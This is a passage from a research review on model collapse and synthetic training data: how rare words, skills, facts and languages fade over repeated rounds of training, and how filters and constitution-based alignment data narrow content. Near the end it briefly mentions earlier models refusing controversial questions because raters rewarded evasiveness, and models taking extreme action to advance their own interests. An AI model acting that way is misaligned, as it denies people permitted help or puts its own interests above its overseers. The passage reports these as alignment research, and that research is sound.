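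Counting how often a rare category appears can also be misleading. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators over six rounds on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing. By the end, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, although a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags. The noise that the researchers added to generated examples between rounds had turned typical bags into less typical ones. It had also pushed pictures of other items across the classifier's boundary, so the total count of bags didn't show either change.

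## What disappears first

Chance removes rare items before common ones, as the word counts in Le's lineages show. Other factors may matter too, such as a phrase's function or the model's initial skill at a task. A few experiments have followed specific content through repeated rounds of training, including grammatical constructions, mathematical skills and facts that go out of date. Researchers have so far predicted losses for small languages and minority groups more than they have measured them.

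### Iterated learning

Linguists were studying chains of learners long before language models existed. In a typical experiment on iterated learning, one person learns a small artificial language, and that person's answers become what the next person learns from. Over several rounds, irregular forms tend to disappear and the language becomes easier to learn. If the participants never have to use it to communicate, the language can lose words until one word stands for many meanings.

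In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved where such a chain ends up under simple assumptions. Each learner sees some data $d$, chooses a hypothesis $h$ about the language in proportion to its probability given $d$, and produces the data for the next learner. The probability that the next learner chooses $h'$ is

$$P_{t+1}(h') = \sum_d P(h' \mid d) \sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P_t(h)$$

If $P_t(h)$ equals the prior, the probability that learners give each hypothesis before they see any data, then the inner sum is $P(d)$ and the whole expression is $P(h')$, so another round changes nothing. Chains that start with a different distribution move towards the prior. The final language therefore depends on the learners' prior and no longer on the language at the start of the chain.

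A language model's counterpart to a prior is whatever its design and pretraining incline it to write. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used this idea to predict which parts of language a lineage of models loses. The paper calls the parallel a structural correspondence, because nobody has shown that fine-tuned models learn the way the learners in the proof do.

The researchers started from 50,000 passages of the Pile, a public collection of text. In each of ten rounds, LLaMA-2-7B or Mistral-7B wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them, with no fresh text. They ran each condition five times. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so newer models may show losses at a different speed.

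The sampling settings also caused some of the loss. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.8 and top-p sampling, which remove unlikely tokens in every round. After ten rounds, the diversity of grammatical constructions was 2.61 bits at a temperature of 0.5, 3.14 at 0.8 and 3.52 at 1.

### Rare words and constructions

Guo and colleagues used a parser to count 50 types of construction in English and sorted them into four groups by frequency. They measured the diversity of each group by its entropy,

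$$\mathcal{D} = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of construction $c$. After ten rounds with LLaMA-2, the rarest group had kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common group 88%. The parser makes more mistakes on rare constructions, but even if all of those mistakes had exaggerated the loss, the rarest group would have kept only about 39%.

The number of different words in the text halved, from 28,412 to 14,209. The researchers also fitted Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which they interpret as narrowing. But a lower exponent normally means that word frequencies have become more even, which is odd in text that is losing its rare words, so the drop in the number of different words is clearer evidence of narrowing.

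Irregular verbs disappeared in a similar order. By the third round "wrung" had become "wringed", while "went" lasted until the tenth, when a model wrote that someone "goed to the store". The share of regular verb forms rose from 62% to 87% in English and from 48% to 70% in German. A related measure for Turkish rose from 71% to 91%. These changes are surprising because every round restarted from a pretrained model that could already produce "went". A reader would notice "goed" at once, but would be much less likely to notice that a text has no rhetorical questions.

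The most disputable claim is that constructions whose use depends on context disappear before those that depend only on grammar. A cleft sentence such as "It was the beans that made him ill" depends on context because it makes sense only if someone might have blamed something else. For each construction, the researchers recorded the last round in which it kept more than half of its original entropy.

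| Kind of construction | Examples | Average last round above half |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | rhetorical questions; "Stop," said the cook | 3.1 |
| Pragmatic | clefts; "Those beans, I never trusted them" | 4.2 |
| Morphological | passives, comparatives | 6.1 |
| Syntactic | simple sentences with a subject, verb and object | 8.7 |

Guo and colleagues argue that language models are better at producing correct forms than at using them for a purpose. However, clefts and rhetorical questions are also much rarer than simple sentences, which could also explain their early loss. Across the 50 constructions, survival had a correlation of 0.73 with the logarithm of frequency, so frequency alone accounts for about half of the variation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing pragmatic and syntactic constructions that are equally common. The paper is also inconsistent about the predicted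 order, with morphological constructions in the middle in the main text but last in an appendix. There is good evidence that these constructions disappeared early, but it is much less clear that their being pragmatic is the reason.

### Structure that improves before it declines

Most accounts of model collapse predict steady decline. Iterated learning predicts that one property, compositional structure, will improve at first. A language has this property if similar meanings take similar forms. "Ana sent a letter to her aunt" and "The cook handed a plate to the waiter", for example, share both a pattern of roles and a pattern of grammar. Guo and colleagues measured it as

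$$\sigma = r_S(d_M, d_F)$$

where $d_M$ is the difference in meaning between two sentences, $d_F$ is the difference in form, and $r_S$ is the rank correlation between them over many pairs.

In LLaMA-2's lineage, $\sigma$ rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Accuracy on COGS, a test in which a model has to interpret new combinations of familiar parts, went from 34% to 39% and then to 21%. Mistral's $\sigma$ peaked in the same round. According to the theory, early rounds strip out irregularities and make the remaining patterns more consistent. Later rounds also strip out distinctions that the language needs, because nothing in the training rewards text for being understood. (Filtering the text by how well it conveyed information prevented most of the fall.)

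A simpler explanation for the rise is that the first rounds cleaned up messy text. To test this, the researchers started another lineage from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Its $\sigma$ rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. They take the rise as proof that clean-up was not the cause, but 0.02 is about as large as the differences between runs. This control is much stronger evidence for the later fall than for the early rise.

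Even so, the timing of a test can make its results misleading. After three rounds, a developer using COGS would have seen an improvement, although the construction in "'Stop,' said the cook" had already lost more than half of its entropy.

### Strong and weak skills

One skill can also improve while another declines. Luo, Huang and colleagues (*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on mathematics questions written by models of its own lineage. They kept the human-written questions in the training set, and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checked and corrected the answers, so errors in the answers were unlikely to be the main problem. The model still chose what to ask, and they argue that an unguided model writes too many questions of the kinds it already handles well.

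To find out which skills changed, they used DINA, a method from educational testing. Another language model first listed the skills that each question needs. DINA then assumes that a student can properly solve question $j$ only with all of those skills:

$$\eta_j = \prod_k \alpha_k^{q_{jk}}, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = (1-s)^{\eta_j}\, g^{\,1-\eta_j}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is 1 if the student has skill $k$ and 0 if not, and $q_{jk}$ is 1 if question $j$ needs that skill. So $\eta_j$ is 1 only when the student has every required skill. The slip rate $s$ is the chance that a student with every required skill gets the question wrong, and the guess rate $g$ is the chance that a student missing at least one gets it right. Luo and colleagues set both to 0.1.

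The method infers a model's skills from its answers. If a model solves questions that need only arithmetic but fails questions that need arithmetic and scheduling, its likely weakness is scheduling. When a question needs a single skill, a right answer multiplies the odds that the model has that skill by 9 (0.9/0.1), and a wrong answer divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, three right answers and one wrong one give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

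After training on the accumulated synthetic questions, the model's scores rose for skills that were already strong, such as handling data and money, and fell for weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the mathematics test went from 78.3% to 78.0% after five rounds of training on questions written with the same prompt, a difference within the variation between runs. A gain in money problems can offset a loss in algebra, so the average may not reveal the loss.

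The size of these changes is uncertain, because fixed slip and guess rates exaggerate small differences. If a model answers 52 of 100 single-skill questions correctly, the odds that it has the skill are $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1. If it answers 48 correctly, the odds are 6,561 to 1 against, so a drop of four questions looks like the complete loss of a skill. Luo and colleagues treat the scores as a rough guide for writing new questions, and no expert checked which skills the language model had assigned to each question.

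Random noise alone would probably not produce the pattern, because it tends to push extreme scores back towards the middle. But the paper's main chart shows only a selection of skills. For other tests in physics, mathematics and science, the paper describes a milder pattern, in which weak skills often improve little or get worse. Plain accuracy for each skill, with error bars, would be more convincing.

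### New words and outdated facts

When the world changes, a model can also fall behind on recent material. Le tested this with text that moved gradually through Darwin's book and then Melville's, which kept introducing new words. With 30% fresh text, the trigram lineages kept 81% of the rare words in a fully fresh dataset when the source text didn't change, and 70% when it was entirely new in each round. Text copied from an earlier model cannot contain words that first appeared later. OPT-125m showed no such effect on Wikipedia text; it kept about 70% either way.

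When someone moves to another city, older text about where they live becomes wrong, whereas new words don't make older ones wrong. In Le's world of 2,000 invented people, each person could move to another city between rounds, and the fresh text always gave their current city. Le had OPT-125m complete sentences such as "X lives in" and took the most probable of 50 cities as its answer. The table shows the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over rounds six to ten of three runs.

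| Chance of moving in each round | Restarted models: right | Restarted: outdated | Inheriting models: right | Inheriting: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on fresh text gave the correct city for 52% to 55% of people at every rate and an outdated one for at most 3%.

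The remaining answers named cities where the person had never lived. At the fastest rate, these made up 80% of the restarted models' answers and 51% of the inheriting models'. The test had no "I don't know" option, so the models named a city even when they lacked the fact.

A random wrong guess can also name a city where the person used to live. By these rounds, a person who moves 40% of the time has about three former cities among the 49 wrong answers, so about 6% of random wrong guesses would count as outdated. Such guesses could account for most of the restarted models' 8% and all of the 3% among models trained on fresh text, but less than a quarter of the inheriting models' 21%. The firmest conclusion is that models that keep their predecessor's weights also keep its old facts.

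Le adds a second line to the chain equation to describe outdated items. With $z_t$ as the share of items for which generation $t$ has an old value,

$$z_{t+1} = (1-F)\,s\,(u\,q_t + z_t)$$

An item becomes outdated when the fact changes after one model has learned it correctly and the next model copies the old value. It stays outdated as long as later models copy it and fresh data do not correct it. Suppose that in each round fresh data supply 40% of items, copying keeps 80% of the rest and 10% of facts change. After enough rounds, the shares settle at about 70% right, 7% outdated and 23% missing.

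Le set $F$ and $s$ from lineages in which nobody moved and used these values to predict the other lineages. For restarted models, the predicted share of outdated answers was off by an average of 1.5 percentage points for people mentioned a few times and 2.5 points for those mentioned about once. These errors are large, since only 2% to 8% of all answers are outdated. The equation failed for the most frequently mentioned people and fit inheriting models poorly.

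An outdated answer is harder to spot than a missing one, because it was once correct and older sources still support it. A coverage audit that checks only whether a model has an address for each person would count outdated addresses as covered.

### Languages with little text online

Rare languages seem likely to suffer early, for the same reason that rare words do. *Position*, the 2026 paper on communities with little written text online, also expects the synthetic share of their data to grow faster. It suggests that the amount of model-written text in a language may depend on the number of speakers, while the amount of human-written text depends more on money and internet access. For example, two languages might have the same number of speakers, but one has 100 million human-written pages and the other has 1 million. If speakers of each publish a million model-written pages, the synthetic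 share is about 1% in the first language and 50% in the second.

This is a prediction, and current figures for the web do not clearly support it. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on pages in other languages, although an average over all other languages could hide a small language with a much higher share. The paper also gives a reason for optimism. People usually tell a model which language to write in, so a small language is less likely than a rare topic to disappear by chance. Its dialects and less common expressions could still disappear.

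The paper's own experiment is preliminary. It measured how predictable sentences in several Latin-alphabet languages were to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and then added generated sentences. The predictability distributions shifted most for Swedish and Polish. Neither is a small language online, and GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, so the result gives little information about endangered languages.

There is better evidence that teachers are weaker in some languages from the start. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) had ten models write training data in six languages and trained 240 students on the results. They scored each teacher on the quality of its data and on how much its students improved. The teachers' average score was 1.4 for German and −0.6 for Arabic. The languages' ranking by score closely followed their ranking by share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of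 0.886.

Six languages are very few for a correlation, and the researchers call the trend suggestive. All six have many millions of speakers and plenty of text online. The students were probably also pretrained on more German than Arabic, so the difference may not come from the teachers alone. The researchers warn that the gap between languages could widen as more developers rely on synthetic data, but they tested only one round of training and did not measure this.

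They did look directly at what teachers leave out in Tagalog, the basis of the Philippines' national language. A native speaker on the team rated 50 examples from each of three teachers for cultural accuracy, without knowing which model had written them. A score of 5 meant consistent and correct Filipino context, while generic text or text with a Western setting scored low. Gemma 3 27B averaged 4.22, Aya Expanse 3.32 and GPT-4o mini 2.74. Aya Expanse wrote less fluent Tagalog than GPT-4o mini (2.48 against 2.80), so ranking these two by fluency alone would have reversed their order on cultural accuracy. With only one rater, the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst teacher is large.

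### Gaps between social groups

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested whether repeated training on synthetic text strengthens or weakens a model's social biases. It trained models repeatedly on synthetic biographies and describes the outcome as bias amplification. It also trained models repeatedly on the human-written biographies, which helps to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of extra training. Earlier work on collapse mostly measured how well models predict text and how far their output drifts from the original data, and neither measure shows directly how a model treats different groups. The experiment used only one dataset, and biographies are a narrow kind of text.

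Bias can also appear where the original data look balanced. *Position* cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues (not the AFCS paper), in which GPT-2 began to favour right-leaning media after repeated fine-tuning on a politically balanced set of American news. *Position* adds that most experiments on collapse have used theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or languages with plenty of data. Its wider forecast, that minority viewpoints will fade from each new generation of models, therefore remains largely untested.

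Luo and colleagues cite work by Roe and colleagues (2026), who repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own outputs and found that most behavioural traits stabilised instead of growing stronger.

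## How filters remove more of what is rare

In most of the lineages described so far, each model trained on everything its predecessor wrote. Developers rarely do this. They have a model write more text than they need, then use grammar checkers, classifiers or other language models to choose which part to keep, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*.

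Filtering a model's training data can raise its average accuracy, even when the filter is poor. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained models on arithmetic examples written by another model. Without a filter, a model trained on 10 million of these examples did worse than the model that wrote them, which had learned from only 200,000. With a filter, the new model began to beat the old one when filter quality reached about 0.6, on a scale from 0.5 (choosing at random) to 1 (no mistakes).

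A filter can remove a larger share of rare material than random removal would. How much it removes depends on what it measures, which outsiders often don't know. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes filtering answers with a reward model (a model trained to score them) as one of the most widely used but least documented methods of its kind.

### Filters that keep likely text

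Some filters keep the text that a language model finds most predictable. The usual score for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and the filter keeps the texts with the lowest scores. The scoring model can be the one that wrote the text, or a separate one trained on human writing. If one token in a 64-token passage has a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, $S$ rises by about 0.11. The rise is the same whether the token is the correct name of an obscure plant or a mistake.

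Le tested several filters in lineages without fresh text. Each model wrote twice as much as the next one needed, and the filter kept half. The table shows the share of rare words left at the end, and how much worse the trigram models had become at predicting human text. (The trigram figures are for Darwin. Those for *Moby-Dick* follow a similar pattern.)

| Filter | OPT-125m: rare words left | Trigram: rare words left | Trigram: rise in perplexity |
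|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 20% | 7.7-fold |
| Random half | 57% | 20% | 7.7-fold |
| Likeliest half, scored by the model that wrote it | 5% | 24% | 7.9-fold |
| Likeliest half, scored by a model of human text | – | 2% | 11.2-fold |
| Most word sequences shared with human text | – | 3% | 107.5-fold |
| Most rare words | – | 56% | 12.3-fold |

Discarding half of the text at random made almost no difference, so the losses came from the filters' criteria, not the amount discarded. With OPT-125m, keeping the most likely half also left only 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 for a random half. Filtering by a trigram model's own scores did little harm, probably because they separate likely sentences from unlikely ones less sharply than a neural network's do.

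Using human text as the filter's standard did not protect rare words. The sentences most similar to a book's typical sentences contain few of its rare words, and here the filter favored such sentences twelve times in a row.

Filtering in favour of rare words kept nearly three times as many of them as using no filter, but the models trained on the filtered text became worse at predicting human text. The filter selected only for rare words, and a weak model puts many of these into garbled sentences, so the filter kept the surrounding errors too.

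These models are small and were trained without fresh text, and Le cites two results that make the effect of filtering less clear. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that choosing synthetic text by its overlap with human text had little effect when they mixed the two kinds of text token by token. Drayson and colleagues (2025) prevented collapse by using a machine-text detector to select text. Le suggests that such a detector penalises whatever models overuse, which would make it nearly the opposite of a likelihood filter.

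Keeping old data limits average error in unfiltered lineages, but it does not remove the problem when a filter is used. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that fit a bell curve. Suppose a filter keeps the half of each batch closest to the average, which has only 14% of the batch's variance. If the next model trains on that half alone, 14% of the original variance is left after one round and 2% after two. If every selected batch instead joins a growing pool that includes the original data, and all batches are the same size, the variance takes ten rounds to fall to 14%. It then keeps falling towards zero, roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.86}$ after $t$ rounds, whereas without the filter it would settle above zero.

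Qiao and colleagues worried that hospitals and banks may have to judge synthetic data against their own incomplete records, so they tested filters on image generators using skewed reference collections. On CIFAR-10, three existing filters scored between 0.35 and 0.47 for variety after ten rounds, while random selection scored 0.48. But on photographs of faces, the same filters scored 0.46 to 0.51 and random selection scored 0.28, so filtering against a skewed reference is not always worse than random selection.

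### Filters that keep high-scoring text

Another common method is to have a model write several answers to each prompt and keep the ones that a reward model scores highest or a user prefers. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers repeat this with a fixed score. Their example was Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. The pictures users choose to enlarge end up in a public dataset.

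Let $r(x)$ be the score of output $x$ and $p_t(x)$ its share of what the model produces in round $t$. If the filter chooses from many candidates, and the chance of choosing each one is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Suppose 1% of a model's bean recipes include the warning about undercooking, and the reward model scores them 0.5 lower because they are longer. Each round multiplies the ratio of recipes with the warning to recipes without it by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. After ten rounds, the ratio falls from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 14,700. If both kinds of recipe had the same score, the ratio would stay the same apart from chance losses, however rare the warning was. In this theory, a fixed score removes rare material only if that material scores lower than the alternatives.

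If the rounds continue, only the highest-scoring outputs remain. Ferbach and colleagues also show that, with many candidates, $t$ rounds of this filtering have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of $1/t$ for moving away from the original model. A developer who only fine-tunes on selected outputs may therefore be optimising for a preference quite strongly without intending to.

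Filtering by a score can remove a kind of content even if the score doesn't measure that content. In one of their experiments, the score was an image classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever the label was. Over repeated rounds, some of the ten image classes still grew at the expense of others, presumably because the classifier was more confident about them. When two thirds of the training images in each round were real, the classes stayed roughly equal.

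Later work by Wei, Xie and colleagues, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), also lets users' tastes change as they see more of the model's output. When users started out preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so the initial preference probably caused most of this rise.

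With 90% real images in each round, the classes stayed close to equal. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to a single stable mix, whatever users prefer at the start. But with this experiment's settings, their formula guarantees this only if less than one ten-billionth of the data is synthetic, so the evidence for more practical amounts of real data comes from the experiments.

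Filtering by a good score can also preserve variety. Guo and colleagues compared keeping all the passages, a random 70%, and the 70% that scored best on three tasks. LLaMA-2-13B, a larger model than the one that wrote the passages, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and whether a summary kept its meaning.

| LLaMA-2-7B lineage | At the start | No filter, round 10 | Random 70%, round 10 | Best-scoring 70%, round 10 |
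|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional structure ($\sigma$) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on COGS | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular verb forms in English | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

Only the task-scored filter sustained compositional structure. It also preserved more grammatical variety, with 4.28 bits of construction diversity after ten rounds, compared with 3.14 without a filter and 3.21 with the random filter. Flan-T5-XL, a scoring model from a different family, gave almost the same result for compositional structure (0.47), so a shared family style did not explain the result.

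The protection was only partial. Irregular verbs still declined, and compositional structure had already slipped from a peak of 0.51 in the fifth round. Guo and colleagues combined the three tasks into one score, so their results don't show which tasks mattered. They also measured grammar rather than facts, and a passage can be clear, consistent and easy to summarise even if it leaves out the bean warning.

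### Filters that check answers

For mathematics and code, a developer can keep only the attempts whose final answer matches a known one. This filter brings in information from outside the model, so Le argues that it should do less damage than a filter based on resemblance. Le did not test this kind of filter or one based on a reward model.

A filter that keeps only correct solutions can leave few or none for hard problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. With ten attempts at each, the filter keeps about nine solutions to the easy problem, and there is an 82% chance that it keeps none for the hard one. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to 13%. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) allows more attempts as difficulty increases, for example 2, 10 and 100. *DART-Math* (2024) keeps sampling until each problem has a set number of correct solutions,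 but some problems never reach that number. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports that the imbalance grows when a model trains on its own selected solutions over several rounds.

The checking program can also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time. But they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, and 35% to 58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. These were usually rejected because of their language, formatting or notation, and *TinyV* (2025) also found these causes to be the most common. A developer who reads only the accepted answers would find almost no errors, and would not see that the filter had discarded correct answers written in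 an unusual but valid way.

No program can check whether advice about a care home for someone's father gives enough weight to the father's wishes, so a dataset built only from questions a program can check leaves out such advice.

### The verifier's own limits

No filter can add a bean warning that the model never wrote, and over many rounds the filter's own mistakes matter more and more.

Yi and colleagues studied this in regression, with a verifier that accepts an example if it lies close enough to the verifier's own prediction. Let $\theta_k$ be the rule that the model has learned after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$ the rule at the centre of what the verifier accepts. Then

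$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, and the noise fades if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The true rule does not appear in the formula. The model ends up at the verifier's rule, and a stricter verifier only gets it there faster.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1 and the model's estimate starts at −3. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between model and verifier, the model is almost right after six rounds. It then moves away from the truth and settles at 1. That is still better than −3, but a developer who stopped after six rounds would have had a better model. If the model had started at 3, it would have improved in every round and settled at 1. In this theory, a verifier can therefore improve a model in the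 long run only up to the verifier's own level.

Experiments with more complex models gave broadly similar results. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own output for 40 rounds, using a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits to filter that output. The generator improved quickly, then levelled off close to the quality of one trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off earlier or even got worse. The researchers had to select the best images of each digit separately, because the easiest digits to generate would otherwise have dominated. They think the verifier still rejected too many of the images that were harder to generate.

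*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar reversal, in which performance rose and then fell when developers used the same amount of synthetic data in every round and filtered it with a reward model. Verifiers may also share the generator's errors, in which case they accept the mistakes they should catch.

### Removing errors and keeping rare truths

A filter that works well on average can work badly on rare material because it was trained on fewer examples of it. Suppose a model writes 100,000 documents, 1% on rare subjects and the rest on common ones, and 80% of each group are correct. A filter makes the right decision on 95% of the common documents and 60% of the rare ones, and within each group it is equally accurate at keeping correct documents and discarding wrong ones.

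| Documents | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 79,200 | 75,240 |
| Common, wrong | 19,800 | 990 |
| Rare, correct | 800 | 480 |
| Rare, wrong | 200 | 80 |

The filter reduces the share of wrong documents from 20% to 1.4%. But it also removes 40% of the correct rare documents and only 5% of the correct common ones, and the rare subjects' share of the dataset falls from 1% to 0.73%. A test on a random sample of documents would probably not reveal this, since the filter's overall accuracy is 94.65%.

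Repeated filtering makes the imbalance worse. If each new model reproduces the mix of correct documents it trained on, and the developer applies the same filter each time without adding fresh data, the ratio of rare to common correct documents falls by 37% per round, to about a tenth of its original value after five rounds.

The developer could exempt rare subjects from the filter if it could identify them. In the first round, this would keep 320 more correct documents and 120 more wrong ones. The error rate would rise only from 1.4% to 1.5% across the whole dataset, but from 14% back to 20% among rare documents.

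Those errors could do more harm than errors about common subjects. The K2 team defends scattered errors on the grounds that correct examples elsewhere outweigh them, but a fact mentioned only once or twice may have no correct examples. If the only document about kidney beans contains the false claim that soaking makes them safe to eat raw, a student model may be worse off with it than without it. Exempting rare material therefore makes most sense when the developer can check it another way, such as against the source the model used to write it.

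## Alignment data written by AI

Developers also use model-written text to shape how a model behaves. They write a constitution, a document that states the values and conduct they want, and an existing model uses it to produce example situations, answers, critiques and rankings for training the next model. If the developers and the existing model both overlook a consideration, none of this text will contain it.

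### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. After each answer, the researchers drew a principle at random from a list of about ten and had the model criticise its answer using that principle, then revise it. They repeated this several times and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers.

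The resulting model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices with people's ratings of helpfulness to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

If each of four revision rounds draws one of ten principles at random, a particular principle has a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) of not being used on a given prompt. Over more than 180,000 prompts, each principle on the list would still be used tens of thousands of times, but a principle missing from the list would never be used. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and recommend that a wider group of people rework them.

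The prompts and critiques also had a narrow focus. The prompts were attempts to get harmful answers, and a typical critique was meant to identify anything toxic, dangerous or illegal. Advice on care homes that ignores the father's wishes is none of these things, and the prompts would rarely have included a question about care homes. The people who rated helpfulness might have noticed the omission, but the AI-written part of the data was unlikely to correct it.

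The AI-written data filled one gap that human ratings had created. Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the model often refused to discuss controversial questions. The AI-revised answers explained the model's objections instead.

### The constitution as a source of training data

In January 2026, Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its main Claude models that gives reasons for most of its guidance. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to make several kinds of training data: texts that help a model learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. The company can train future versions of Claude on all of this data, so values as well as knowledge can pass from one Claude model to the next.

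*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic asked earlier Claude models and outside experts for feedback on it. If those models had a blind spot, they were unlikely to point out the resulting gap in a draft, and later models with the same blind spot would be unlikely to make up for it when writing training data. Anthropic's staff and the outside experts are therefore the main protection at this step.

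Askell and colleagues try to guard against omissions by giving Claude reasons. Rules often fail to cover a situation, so they want Claude to understand the relevant considerations well enough to work out the rules for itself. They also worry about what a model infers from a rule. If it learns to always recommend professional help when someone talks about emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, it may conclude that protecting itself matters more than the person does.

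Claude is supposed to give weight to the interests of third parties as well as those of the people it works for. A model that has learned this principle could think of the father's wishes even if no training example mentions a care home. But it has to recognise that the principle applies, and Askell and colleagues expect parts of the constitution to be unclear, underspecified or contradictory.

Some researchers instead build constitutions from public feedback, but that feedback can leave out a principle. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Schertel et al., 2026) compared people's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another with survey responses about how AI should behave in general. The reasons were mostly about direct, correct answers, while fairness and safety came up much more often in the survey. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary chats, and people seldom mention a problem that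 the model already avoids. A constitution based on chat ratings alone would therefore give little space to rare but serious harms.

Bell and colleagues use both sources. They use a model to rewrite people's statements as principles, group similar ones with software, and then select the highest-scoring summaries. For the survey, the score depends on how central a principle is among all the statements. The grouping method is meant to keep different values represented, but it assumes at least three statements per group, so a concern that only one person raised could still disappear into a group about something else.

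### Stress tests of model specifications

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for situations in which such a document gives no clear answer. The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones.

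Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios, and judge models scored how strongly each answer favoured a value. At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 scenarios and much more sharply in over 70,000. The researchers then compared five OpenAI models' answers with the Model Spec. All five broke it 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. In these cases, the researchers found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the spec. For example, the principle of assuming good intentions conflicts with the safety rules when a risky request might come from a genuine researcher.

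Three judge models also disagreed about which answers complied. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often the judges agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The result was 0.42. If chance alone would produce agreement half of the time, this corresponds to actual agreement of 71%.

Ambiguities like these matter for training data because the model that writes the examples has to resolve them. If it always resolves one the same way, the student model is trained only on that answer, and the alternatives are missing even though the developer never rejected them.

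The stress test can miss gaps that models share. If all twelve models' responses omit the father's wishes, the responses agree and the scenario looks unproblematic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards the values Claude expresses most strongly, so a value that Claude never expresses would not be on it. The values on the list form about 5.5 million pairs, so 300,000 scenarios could cover at most about 5% of them.

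Other tests start from the document itself. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes an audit that splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then puts models under pressure over several turns of conversation. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of realistic requests that lead a model to break its specification, because fixed sets of tests miss rare failures. Both methods can find where a model departs from the document, but they can't find gaps in the document itself.

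### From principles to training conversations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic turned its constitution into training data. In one dataset, users ask Claude for advice on ethical dilemmas. To make it, the researchers gave a Claude model the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them, in which a model takes extreme action to advance its own interests. The Claude model then listed the principles that seemed relevant. It can omit a principle at this step because it doesn't see the principle's relevance, or because the principle concerns a problem that nobody has thought to worry about.

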